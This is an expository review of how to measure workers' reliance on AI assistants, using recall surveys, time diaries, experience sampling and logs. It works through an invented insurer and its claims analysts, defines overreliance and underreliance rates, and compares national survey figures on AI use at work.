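# Measuring how deeply workers defer to AI assistants with time diaries and experience sampling

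## What it means to defer to an AI assistant, and the quantities to measure

An AI assistant is a program, now usually running on a large language model, that answers questions, drafts text, writes code or carries out a series of steps for a user. Workers defer to an assistant, to varying degrees, when they let its output replace their own work or judgement. A claims analyst at an insurance company may ask for a better word or a summary of a forty-page medical report, or may hand over the whole file and let the assistant work out what the policy covers and write to the customer. The analyst may then check the letter against the file line by line, or send it unchanged.

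Most surveys of AI at work count users, which reveals little about how deeply workers defer to it. Economists call whether a worker uses AI at all the extensive margin, and how much and how deeply a user relies on it the intensive margin. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, separate the two in a survey of 5,512 Korean workers. They found that 51.8% had at some point used generative AI for their work and 37.4% had done so in the preceding week, and they studied daily hours of use only among the recent users. AI use can be common among workers yet take up little of their working time. In American surveys from late 2024, Bick, Blandin and Deming found that 23% of employed people had used generative AI for work in the previous week, but AI assisted only 1 to 5% of all working hours. Hours also measure only part of the intensive margin, since an hour with an assistant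 can consist of light editing or of sending out whatever it drafts.

### Trust and reliance

Researchers who study people and machines distinguish trust from reliance, although everyday speech and many questionnaires conflate them. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help in an uncertain situation. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on what the system produces. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experimental papers, describes trust as a broad impression of a system and reliance as something people decide case by case. One person may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, while another may distrust it but have to rely on it anyway.

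There is evidence that people's reliance on AI does not always match their trust in it. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study, found students who complained that AI was terrible at mathematics but still relied on it because they had nobody else to ask at two in the morning. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites an experiment in which the complexity and uncertainty of a task changed how much people relied on AI but not how much they trusted it. People may also rely on a system they do not particularly trust to save time or reduce their workload.

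*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment that compared participants' self-reported scores on a scale of trust and intended belief with how often they followed the AI's recommendation. The correlation was 0.425, so the scores accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. An employer who surveys staff on their trust in AI therefore learns something about how much they rely on it, but far too little to estimate the amount. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires on the use of generative AI, recommends separate scores for trust, reliance and dependency. Dependency includes a preoccupation with the tool that may not show in any single decision.

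Writing about automation in 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named two opposite failures: misuse, or relying on a machine too much, and disuse, or relying on it too little. In 2004, Lee and See turned attention to calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the machine can do. *Explain To Decide* (2023) points out that Lee and See gave examples of inappropriate reliance without defining appropriate reliance, and that later researchers' definitions vary. Some later studies tried to get people to take more of the advice, which is sensible only if the advice is good.

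### Four instruments

A recall question asks people to estimate their behaviour over a past period, such as how many hours they spent using AI last week. It is cheap and fits into any survey, but respondents have to remember many short uses and add them up.

A time diary records a whole day as a sequence of activities with start and end times. In the American Time Use Survey, as described in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey Frequently Asked Questions*, an interviewer takes the respondent through the previous day from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m. and asks how long each activity lasted. Coders classify each activity by what the person was doing and disregard the tool, so ordering groceries online counts as grocery shopping. A diary meant to record AI use has to ask about it separately.

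In experience sampling, researchers send people short questions, usually several times a day, about what they are doing at that moment, so they have little to remember. Participants once carried a beeper and a paper questionnaire, but now they mostly use a phone. Peeters, Van Den Noortgate and colleagues (2026) reviewed 162 studies in *Mapping Methodological Variation in Experience-Sampling Research From Design to Data Analysis* and found that the median study ran for 10 days. The standard manual is *The Open Handbook of Experience Sampling Methodology* (Myin-Germeys and Kuppens, 2026).

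A log is a record of use that software makes automatically. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), a field experiment with Microsoft's Copilot assistant, used logs to show that, at the firm with the highest uptake, workers given the tool used it in 75% of the following weeks on average. Logs do not capture the use of tools outside the employer's systems, and they mostly record nothing beyond the conversation. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how users scrutinise AI answers, notes that conversation records show what users type next but leave their beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved.

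### Three quantities

The running example is an invented insurer that employs 200 claims analysts and wants to know how far they defer to AI. All figures about the company are made up.

The simplest quantity is the AI-in-use share:

AI-in-use share = working minutes during which the worker is using AI ÷ all working minutes

The formula above is for a diary. In an experience sampling study, the same quantity is the number of working moments at which people reported using AI, divided by all the working moments they reported on. The denominator covers only working time, so it excludes lunch, and it excludes evenings unless the analyst works then.

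The share of working time spent using AI depends on whose working time is counted. The Bureau of Labor Statistics illustrates this with laundry. Average time spent on laundry is much lower across the whole population than among people who did laundry that day, because some people never wash clothes and the rest don't do so daily. Similarly, if half of a workforce uses AI, and those users have it in use for 20% of their working time, the share across the whole workforce is 10%, assuming everyone works the same hours. Either figure is legitimate, but leaving out which one is reported mixes up the extensive margin (how many workers use AI) and the intensive margin (how much those workers use it). Assistants can also run unattended. An analyst may start one on a file and spend the next half-hour on the phone, and the insurer has to define whether that half-hour counts as use before anybody fills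 in a diary.

Delegation depth is how much of a task's planning, execution and checking the worker hands to the AI. It is a property of the task, and hours of use do not measure it. Suppose two analysts each spend twenty minutes with an assistant on a letter refusing a claim. One has already decided on the grounds for refusal and asks for help putting them politely. The other asks whether the claim should be refused, and adopts the assistant's reasons as well as its wording. Their AI-in-use share is identical, but the second analyst has delegated more of the task. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that people who work with generative AI mainly contribute by specifying objectives, planning the work, selecting and combining outputs, and critically evaluating what the model provides. Depth increases as the AI takes over more of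 these parts. Turning this concept into a scale requires several decisions about which parts of a task count and for how much.

The third quantity concerns what happens to the result:

Unchecked acceptance rate = AI outputs that the worker uses without any check ÷ all AI outputs that the worker receives

The denominator includes outputs that the worker checked and outputs that the worker discarded. Someone who receives 100 drafts, discards 50 after a glance and sends the other 50 unread has a rate of 50%. Dividing by the number of drafts sent would give 100%, a different quantity that fairly describes how that person treats the drafts they keep.

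Counting outputs is easy when the assistant returns one figure or one letter, but harder when the work is a long conversation. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, observe that people may adopt one sentence of an answer and reject the next, or accept its general direction while doubting a particular fact. They also observe that an assistant can shape how a person frames a problem without the person adopting any identifiable piece of text. The unchecked acceptance rate therefore works best where outputs are distinct. It suits the summaries, coverage decisions and letters of a claims office fairly well, but not an hour of talking through a difficult case with a chatbot.

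### Why none of these is overreliance

How long workers use AI, how much of a task they hand over, and how much they check all describe how people work, but they don't establish overreliance. Workers overrely on AI when they use output that is wrong, or when they lean on AI to a degree that harms a stated goal such as accuracy or understanding. An analyst might use AI all day, hand over entire tasks, check nothing, and still make no mistakes because the assistant happened to be right every time. Another might use it for only five minutes a week and copy out a settlement figure with a digit missing.

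When an output is plainly right or wrong, there are four cases, a scheme that follows *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022).

| | Worker uses the output as it stands | Worker rejects or corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| Output is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| Output is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate: the worker caught the error |

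Each row yields a rate with a denominator of its own:

Wrong-output acceptance rate = wrong outputs that the worker uses without correcting the error ÷ all wrong outputs received

Underreliance rate = right outputs that the worker rejects ÷ all right outputs received

Without separate denominators, the insurer would only be counting how often analysts went along with the AI, so an analyst with a very accurate assistant would look gullible and one with a poor assistant would look discerning. This mistake is common. Raees and Papangelis found that eight of their 22 papers reported the share of decisions in which people agreed with the AI, and eight reported the share in which people switched to its answer, neither of which distinguishes good advice from bad.

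Researchers have not settled on one formula for overreliance, and the choice affects the results. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommender*, had 140 people sort news items into business, entertainment or politics with an AI's help. They measured overreliance as the number of wrong final answers given after wrong advice, divided by the number of times the advice was wrong. Because there were three categories, a participant who rejected the AI's wrong answer of "business" but chose "politics", which was also wrong, would count as overreliant despite having overruled the AI. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a narrower rule, counting overreliance only when the person was right at first, the AI was wrong, and the person changed their answer.

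The two rules disagree most sharply when the worker and the AI would have made the same mistake. The broader rule, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, counts this as overreliance. The narrower rule excludes it because agreement doesn't prove influence. The narrower rule better isolates the AI's effect on the person, but it requires knowing what the person thought beforehand, and 20 of the 22 papers obtained this by making participants commit to an answer before they saw the AI's. Claims offices don't work that way, so at work the wrong-output acceptance rate is usually the only one of the two measures available, and it includes some errors the analyst would have made unaided. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) takes the comparison furthest by judging whether AI advice is better than, similar to or worse than the answer the person would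 have reached alone.

Published rates can also look contradictory because their denominators differ. Vasconcelos and colleagues call overreliance the most frequent kind of error in experiments on AI-assisted decisions. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), in which teams answered quiz questions with two AI helpers, reports the reverse. People missed 3.9% of the opportunities for help, and the AI misled them on 1.7% of the occasions when they had started out right. The 1.7% should not be compared with a wrong-output acceptance rate, which is a share of the occasions when the AI was wrong.

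Much office work has no correct answer to check against. For such work, Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by outcomes. They define overreliance as relying on the AI and failing to achieve the desired result, and underreliance as failing without the AI when using it would have brought success. The stated goal thus replaces the correct answer used in the table, and it can be something other than accuracy. A trainee analyst who accepts only accurate summaries may still never learn to read a medical report. If the insurer has said that trainees are to learn this, the trainee is overrelying, even with a wrong-output acceptance rate of zero. The weakness of the proposal is that outcomes have many causes. A customer may appeal against a sound letter, so a bad result after using AI is evidence of overreliance only if there is some comparison with what would have happened otherwise.

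The unchecked acceptance rate still has some value. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that heavy reliance with little verification may be a warning sign even when the usual measures look healthy. An analyst who never checks is exposed to the assistant's next error, though this exposure can differ greatly from actual harm.

### Two analysts with the same rate

Two analysts at the invented insurer, A and B, each receive 100 outputs from the assistant, of which 5 are wrong. Each uses 40 outputs unchecked and checks the other 60, catching 80% of the errors in the outputs they check. They differ only in which outputs they leave unchecked. A skips checks without regard to risk, so errors are as common among the unchecked outputs as among the rest. B skips checks only on a kind of claim where 1% of outputs are wrong.

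| Invented figures | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked acceptance rate | 40% | 40% |
| Wrong outputs used unchecked | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Wrong outputs that reach a check | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Of these, errors the check misses | 0.6 | 0.92 |
| Wrong outputs that get through | 2.6 | 1.32 |
| Wrong-output acceptance rate | 52% | 26% |

The fractions are averages over many such batches. The two analysts have the same unchecked acceptance rate, but B lets through half as many errors.

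The arithmetic fits in one line. Write *c* for the share of errors that a check catches and *u* for the share of the wrong outputs that go unchecked. Then

wrong-output acceptance rate = 1 − *c*(1 − *u*)

For A, *u* is 2 out of 5, or 0.4, and the rate is 1 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.52. For B, *u* is 0.4 out of 5, or 0.08, and the rate is 1 − 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.264. The unchecked acceptance rate is not in the formula. It can limit *u*, but it hardly does so here, because the 40 unchecked outputs might include all five errors or none. An analyst with a 40% unchecked acceptance rate could therefore have a wrong-output acceptance rate anywhere from 20% to 100%. Even checking every output would not bring the rate below 20%, because the checks miss one error in five.

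### When it is reasonable not to check

B's habits look sensible, because whether to check depends on how much effort the check takes, how often the output is wrong, and how much damage an uncaught mistake does. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026), a theoretical paper on reading work produced with AI, derives that verifying an answer is at least as good as trusting it whenever the probability of error is at least the effort of verifying divided by the damage from an error. If verifying takes enough effort, it is never the best option, and the reader must choose between trusting the answer and ignoring it.

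Checks at the invented insurer catch only 80% of errors, so each check is worth a little less. On the claims that B leaves alone, 100 checks would prevent 0.8 of a mistake, so checking would be worthwhile only if a mistake cost more than 125 times as much as a check. Among B's other 60 outputs, 7.7% are wrong, which lowers the break-even point to about 16 times. B's choice of what to check is therefore reasonable if a mistake costs between 16 and 125 times as much as a check. A's choice is harder to justify, because the error rate is 5% both in the claims A checks and in those A leaves alone, and the break-even point is 25 times for both. Whatever a mistake costs, A should have checked either everything or nothing, unless the claims differed in how much was at stake or how long they took to check.

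Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out a fuller version in minutes. If there is an error, the worker needs an average of 5 minutes to find it and 10 more to repair it. If the error escapes, it takes somebody 600 minutes to put things right. The first minute of checking has a roughly one in five chance of finding an existing error, and each find saves 590 minutes. Checking is worth starting if the error rate, times one fifth, times 590, exceeds the one minute it takes, so a rational worker uses the output without reading it when the error rate is below about 0.85%.

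Nobody tells the worker the AI's error rate. By Lijo's calculation, to be 95% confident that it is below 0.85%, one must audit 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. Few people who have stopped checking have done such an audit. Trusting the AI too much can also waste more time than trusting it too little. In Lijo's example, if the AI errs often enough, a worker who believes it to be ten times more reliable than it is saves about 12 minutes a task by the clock, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the escaped errors are counted. A worker who underestimates its reliability by the same factor loses about 7 minutes.

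In the model, a worker who judges the AI's error rate correctly and checks the optimal amount lets through about 0.85 errors per hundred outputs, whatever the AI's error rate, as long as it is above 0.85%. That is 8.5% of the errors if 10% of outputs are wrong, and 42% if 2% are wrong. Below the threshold, the worker lets every error through. So as assistants improve, the wrong-output acceptance rate will rise even among workers who check sensibly, while the number of mistakes that reach customers stays level and then declines. The rate measures overreliance in the sense of wrong outputs used, but judging whether workers behaved badly also requires knowing the error rate and the stakes.

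Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments to test whether people weigh effort and reward in this way. The 731 participants had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Adding an explanation to the AI's answer reduced overreliance on hard mazes, where following the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze, but made no difference on easy ones. Overreliance also dropped when explanations were easier to follow and when the researchers paid more for a correct answer. Solving a maze is very different from handling an insurance file, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people accept wrong answers simply because they are credulous.

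They also suggest where in an office workers will skip checks. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, argues that a tool pays for itself even with every output reviewed if checking is much cheaper than producing, as when software extracts fields from a form, but not where checking costs nearly as much as making the decision. A claims analyst can compare a policy number with a scan in seconds. To check whether an injury falls under an exclusion, the analyst has to reason through the case again, which is the work the assistant was supposed to save.

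Rejecting a correct answer and accepting a wrong one seldom do equal harm, and it also matters who is harmed. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) gives the example of community health workers using a medical chatbot. If a health worker rejects a correct answer, they fall back on training, supervisors and colleagues, and the patient receives the ordinary standard of care. If they act on a wrong answer, they may give the patient the wrong dose.

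In a firm, the person who saves effort by not checking the AI's work often does not bear the loss from an error. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses how much to delegate and how hard to verify, and an employer with different stakes in the result. In its illustrative numbers, the worker succeeds at a task 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the employer gains 14 and loses 12. If the worker cannot spot the AI's errors, and doing the task by hand takes 3 units of effort (of which the employer bears three tenths), then working by hand is worth 1.5 to the worker and 6.6 to the employer. Passing on the AI's answer unchecked is worth 3.1 to the worker and 4.9 to the employer. The worker therefore does better by delegating without checking, even with no bias or misplaced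 trust, and the employer does worse. A better AI or new incentives for staff would not dependably fix this, since Huang and colleagues find that either can raise the employer's return over one range and lower it over another.

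## What existing surveys ask about the amount of AI use

National surveys regularly report how many workers use AI, how many days a week they use it, and how much time they think it saves them. Only a few also estimate the AI-in-use share. One poll asks how much of a task workers hand over to AI. None of these surveys asks directly about checking, and the closest question is about editing.

### The main surveys

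The fullest figures on the amount of use come from the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 each quarter. The economists who run it define generative AI, name examples such as ChatGPT, and ask employed people, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" Those who used it in the previous week then report how many workdays they used it and how much time they spent actively using it on those days (Bick, Blandin and Deming, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, 2026). The time measure excludes any time when an assistant runs unattended.

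The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the previous week, and it assisted 6.3% of all working hours. The 6.3% is an AI-in-use share for the whole workforce. Among the previous week's users, the share is about 16% if they work as many hours as everyone else.

The share of workers who count as AI users depends heavily on the period a survey covers. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* reports that 55% of workers in a March 2026 household survey had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 listed tasks. In February 2026, Gallup found that 50% used it at least a few times a year, according to The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026). *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 45%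 in a Northeastern University survey in summer 2026 used it for work at least monthly.

The figures agree surprisingly well over shorter periods. Of the Census Bureau's 55%, seven in ten had used AI in the last week, or 38.5% of all workers, compared with 39.2% in the Real-Time Population Survey. About a quarter of the 55% had used it every day, or 13% of all workers, the same as Gallup's figure for daily use. Some of this agreement may be luck, because the surveys differ in how they define AI and recruit people.

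The European Central Bank has a consumer survey covering 11 euro area countries. In 2026, 52% of workers surveyed used AI, on about three days a week on average, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study*. The Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) includes a question on how often people "interact" with AI in general, but its only question about AI use at work is a yes-or-no question about chatbots. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has commissioned several polls from the pollster Ipsos. Ipsos (2026) published the questions and results of a March poll, and Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) covers a July poll.

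| Survey | What people report, and for what period | Answer options | Latest result | Quantity covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-Time Population Survey, US | Workdays with generative AI last week; active time on those days; extra hours needed without it | One, more than one or every workday; under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to 1 hour, 1 to 4 hours, over 4 hours; under 1 to over 4 extra hours | Spring 2026: 6.3% of all hours assisted, 2.2% saved | AI-in-use share |
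| U.S. Census Bureau household survey | Use of AI for 11 tasks; days of use last week; extra hours needed without it | Every day, at least one day, none; bands of hours, plus "no time saved" and "took longer" | March 2026: 55% had used it; 31% of last week's users saved one to two hours | None |
| European Central Bank consumer survey | Use at work; days a week; hours saved a week | Days and hours | 2026: 52% use it; the median user saves three hours | None |
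| Lazer and colleagues, US | How often they use AI for work; hours saved a week | Frequency and hours | Summer 2026: 45% use it monthly; 33% save at least an hour a week | None |
| Suh and Oh, Korea | Use last week; daily hours of use; change in hours and output for each task | Hours; output now, if output before AI was 100 | Mid-2025: working time down 3.8% among last week's users | AI-in-use share |
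| Pew Research Center, US | How often they interact with AI; whether they ever use chatbots for tasks at work | "Almost constantly" to "less often"; yes or no | October 2025: about one in five workers used AI on the job | None |
| Ipsos for Epoch AI, US | Days of use in the past week, for any purpose; amount of use on the heaviest day | 1, 2–5 or 6–7 days; a little, a moderate amount, a lot | March 2026: 62% of users chose "a little", 6% "a lot" | Delegation, by one yes-or-no question |
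| Epoch AI, US | For each of ten work tasks, how much AI does and how much they edit its output | Part of the task, or most or all of it; unchanged to mostly redone | July 2026: 66% of outputs kept with minor edits at most | Delegation depth, roughly |

Pew's figure in the table comes from an earlier survey wave than the questions do. Epoch AI cites this figure but warns that it is not directly comparable with Epoch AI's own.

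### From answer bands to hours

Respondents to the Real-Time Population Survey tick bands, and the researchers turn these into hours by working out the least and the most that each pair of answers allows:

lower bound = fewest days × shortest time per day

upper bound = most days × longest time per day

A hypothetical claims analyst worked 40 hours over five days. She used AI on "more than one" workday but not every workday, so on two to four days, for 15 minutes to an hour each day. Her total was therefore between half an hour (2 × 15 minutes) and four hours (4 × 1 hour). The researchers take the midpoint, 2.25 hours, which is 5.6% of her working hours.

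The top band, more than four hours a day, has no upper limit, so the researchers use the length of the working week as the limit. Someone who works 40 hours a week and ticks this band and "every workday" used AI for between 20 and 40 hours, and the researchers count 30. For the national figure, they add up everybody's AI-assisted hours, counting non-users as zero, and divide by all hours worked.

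For late 2024, the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025) estimated that people who had used AI in the previous week did so for between 6.0% and 24.9% of their hours. The researchers later revised the 2024 results because they had changed the order of the questions. But the range is wide because of the bands, so a larger sample would not narrow it.

Using the midpoint is a convention, and it gives a slightly high estimate. If the analyst used AI on the middle number of days (three) for the middle length of time (37.5 minutes), her total would be just under 1.9 hours. The midpoint of the two bounds is 20% higher because the upper bound combines the most days with the longest time. Bands also hide changes in use. If someone goes from 70 minutes of AI a day to three and a half hours, they stay in the same band, and the increase does not appear in the national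 series.

The FRED Blog attributes part of the rise in assisted hours, from 4.1% to 6.3% in about a year and a half, to existing users relying on AI more heavily. But Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, used the same survey and found that average weekly hours among people who use AI for work stayed flat between November 2024 and May 2026. Most of the growth therefore seems to come from new users (the extensive margin), although an influx of light users could mask heavier use by existing ones. Trends within single occupations are even harder to follow. In computing and mathematical jobs, the assisted share fell from 11.9% to 9.7% during 2025 and then rose to 15.1% by spring 2026, but some of that movement is probably sampling noise.

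### Hours saved are imagined, not remembered

The same respondents also estimate the time AI saves. The survey asks them to imagine that they had no access to AI last week and to answer "How many additional hours of work would you have needed" to get the same amount done. Workers have to guess how long each job would have taken by hand, because they have no week without AI to remember. They can also misremember how long they used AI, but that time has a true value, which a log might contain.

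The worker must also decide what "the same amount" includes. In Ipsos's March poll, 15% of employed AI users had started doing tasks at work that they wouldn't have done without AI. An analyst who now adds a summary to every file, because it takes a minute with AI, might count the hours needed to write all those summaries by hand and report a large time saving without having gained any free time.

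The Real-Time Population Survey has no answer option for workers whom AI slowed down. Its lowest band is less than one additional hour, as Bick, Blandin and Deming explain in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026). The Census Bureau let respondents report that AI had saved them no time or had slowed them down. Among people who had used AI in the last week, 10% reported no saving and 3% reported losing time. Epoch AI asked workers to report task by task and found that about one in six AI-assisted tasks now takes longer than before.

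Suh and Oh also asked about individual tasks. Respondents picked their main tasks from a list for their occupation, reported how their weekly hours on each had changed, and separately rated their output on a scale where 100 was their output before AI. The correlation between time saved and extra output was only 0.008, so neither can be used to estimate the other.

Published totals can look alike but cover different groups of workers. Suh and Oh's 3.8% is the share of working time saved by people who had used AI in the last week. Across all Korean workers, the saving is 1.4%. The European Central Bank's economists also report 3.8%, but for all workers. They seem to have multiplied the median user's saving, 7.7% of working time, by the 48.8% of workers who both use AI and save time with it. The median doesn't reflect the size of the largest savings, and Lazer and colleagues found that the 9%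 of workers who save eight or more hours a week account for more than half of all the hours saved. A total calculated from the mean would probably be higher, but it would depend heavily on how accurately those workers estimated their savings.

Time saved is a poor measure of reliance. An analyst who sends the assistant's letters without reading them saves more time than one who checks them, so time saved can rise because people have stopped checking.

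### What a change of wording does

The Census Bureau also surveys businesses every two weeks, and it has changed the wording of one question about AI use twice in a year. The question originally asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". On 17 November 2025, the Bureau replaced this phrase with "in any of its business functions". The share of firms answering yes rose from about 10% under the old wording to about 18% at the end of the year, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026).

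Little of that jump can be real growth, since the old figure had risen by only 3.9 percentage points in the whole year to September. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) also shows that the jump in reported use was 47% in professional services and 159% in manufacturing. A manufacturer that uses a chatbot only in its personnel office could truthfully answer no to the first wording and yes to the second.

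Since 19 October 2026, following an executive order, the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, expected the first results under this wording on 5 November. It is unconfirmed whether they appeared then or whether the figure changed. Some managers may take the new term to mean something more advanced than the chatbot their staff use, and answer no. Giving the old and new wordings to random halves of the sample at the same time would test this.

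In Willison's chart, the figure for firms with at least 250 employees was about 12% in September 2025, about 30% in February 2026 and 40.7% in October. The last two figures come from the same question wording, so the rise between them is evidence of growth. The question changed between the first two, so the rise from 12% to 30% reflects both growth and the new wording.

This survey can't measure how much workers defer to AI, however its questions are worded, because it covers firms. It counts a firm as using AI whether one employee uses it or all of them do. The share of firms using AI also depends on how firms are weighted. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when firms are weighted by their number of employees.

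Surveys of individuals have the same problem. Brookings, a think tank, cites a Pew survey in which 57% of American adults said they interacted with AI at least several times a week, though only 33% had ever used a chatbot. "Interacting" can include using a navigation app. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) warns that its October poll may not be comparable with earlier ones, because "past week" became "past 7 days" and the top answer for days of use is now "5 or more".

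### Widespread but shallow

In a paper of August 2026, Bick and colleagues measured AI use by task rather than by job. They identified each respondent's occupation and took its ten most important tasks from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Respondents then marked the tasks they perform and those for which they regularly use generative AI. The survey ran in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026.

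The paper calls adoption "widespread but shallow". More than 80% of occupations and 40% of tasks have adoption rates above 20%, but only 2.8% of tasks have rates above 50%, and none exceeds 70%. "Shallow" here refers to how many of the people who do a task use AI for it, not to how much of the task they hand over, which the paper does not measure.

Insurance claims and policy processing clerks are among the occupations where generative AI use falls furthest short of predictions. Only 34.4% used it for work, compared with the 61% predicted from how well it suits the job. Compliance rules and confidential data are plausible reasons for the gap. Similarly, only 7.9% of workers who check documents for accuracy or compliance use AI for that task.

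Whether someone uses AI for a task depends more on the worker than on the task. The task alone explains about 11% of the variation, and adding the worker's identity raises this to 44%. An employer therefore cannot infer whether an analyst uses AI from the type of claims she handles, or from a colleague who handles the same type.

The paper also compares the survey with studies that sorted chat logs from Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot into O*NET tasks. The two approaches measure different things. In a log, a task's share of chats depends on three factors:

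share of chats ∝ how common the task is × share of its workers who use AI for it × chats per use

If two tasks are equally common and equally likely to involve AI, but one takes ten messages and the other takes one, the first will appear ten times as often in a log that counts messages. Logs also leave out people who don't use AI, so researchers cannot calculate an adoption rate from them without outside data.

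Across 332 kinds of task, the survey's shares of AI use correlate at only 0.34 with Claude's, 0.11 with ChatGPT's and 0.10 with Copilot's. Much of the disagreement comes from a few generic categories. Editing, for example, accounts for 15.1% of ChatGPT use but 0.1% of AI use in the survey. The software that classifies chats usually has the text but not the user's occupation, so it counts polishing a claim refusal letter as editing, whereas under O*NET this would be part of handling the claim. With 37 broader categories, the correlations rise to 0.54 for Claude and ChatGPT and 0.21 for Copilot. The survey is also incomplete, since it covers only ten tasks per occupation and only the AI use that people notice.

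### Questions about delegation and editing

In the March Ipsos poll, 20% of employed AI users said AI now did parts of their job they used to do themselves. This shows that they have delegated some work, but the amount could be anywhere from one paragraph a week to half the job.

Epoch AI's July poll asked 1,106 employed adults, for each of ten tasks, whether AI did part of the work or most or all of it. Most said it did part. Among those who design computer systems or software, 10% said AI did all or nearly all of the task, and the share was below 7% for every other task. The question is a coarse measure of delegation depth because it does not separate planning a task from carrying it out or checking the result.

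The same workers reported keeping 66% of AI outputs with minor edits at most, including 6% with no changes, and heavily reworking or redoing 5%. The first two figures don't measure how often workers accepted output without checking it, since one analyst may compare every sentence of a letter with the file, find nothing wrong and send it unchanged, while another may soften the greeting and never look at the settlement figure. The percentages also come from workers' general descriptions of each task, so a person who produces fifty letters a day counts no more than one who produces a single letter a month.

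In a SurveyMonkey (2026) poll with the broadcaster CNBC, only 6% of AI users said they go to AI first when they meet a task, while 58% said they first try to work things out themselves. SurveyMonkey concluded that workers "show no signs of overreliance". But the answers only describe the order in which people do things, so someone who thinks for a minute and then copies a wrong answer from the assistant still counts among the 58%.

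## How far remembered use departs from recorded use

Most of the survey figures above depend on memory. A worker who ticks "15 minutes to 1 hour" or reports saving three hours a week usually has no record to consult, so the answer can be wrong even if the question is well worded. To measure the error, researchers ask people how much they used a phone, a website or a chatbot and compare the answers with a log. There are dozens of such comparisons for phones and social media, but only a few for AI.

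### How people arrive at an answer

A claims analyst answering a survey question about how many hours she used AI last week might recall each occasion, estimate its length and add up the total. This works for a few distinct events, such as two long sessions on a disputed fire claim. She might instead multiply a typical day's use by the number of days, so that about half an hour a day for five days makes two and a half hours. This is quicker, but it is inaccurate if some days weren't typical, such as one she spent on a training course. Or she might guess from her self-image, picking a small number if she thinks of herself as someone who hardly uses AI.

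Frequent, short and habitual acts are the hardest to count, because counting requires separate memories and the fortieth request to shorten a sentence is much like the thirty-nine before it. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, add that people use digital media in many tiny interactions, often while doing something else, so it is hard to say where use begins and ends. Both problems arise when the analyst writes a letter with an assistant open in a side panel. She will probably base her answer on a usual rate or her image of herself, so it will describe what she believes she does.

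Some evidence suggests that people's beliefs about how much they use AI are too low. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked one group whether they would rather do various small tasks alone or with AI, and gave another group the same tasks with a chatbot available. The first group chose AI for 33% of tasks, and the second used it for 47%. On five of the tasks, including adding 27 and 56, an average of 2.3% of the first group expected to use AI, while 21% to 54% of the second group did, depending on the task. The first group made forecasts rather than recalling past use, and different people did the tasks. Still, people who answer a recall question from their self-image rely on the same kind of belief.

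Two further errors affect the numbers people give. Telescoping means misplacing an event in time, often by pulling an older event into the period in question. If the analyst's long session on the fire claim was nine days ago, she may include it in "last week". Heaping means answers pile up on round numbers, such as 30 minutes or five hours. It can hide real change, since someone whose use rises from four and a half hours to five and a half may answer "five" both times.

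### Phones and social media

Parry and colleagues pooled 106 effect sizes from 47 studies that had both self-reports and logs. Of these effect sizes, 66 compared the reported amount of use with the logged amount, in samples totalling about 52,000 people. The pooled correlation was 0.38 (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.42), so reported use accounts for only about 14% of the variation in logged use. The correlation was similar whether people reported time or the number of uses.

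A correlation shows whether people who report more use also use more, but not whether their reports are accurate. To assess accuracy, Parry and colleagues examined 49 comparisons between a sample's average reported use and its average logged use. Only three reported averages (6%) fell within 5% of the logged average, while 23 were too high and 23 too low. Individual answers must typically be further off than the averages, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel when averaged.

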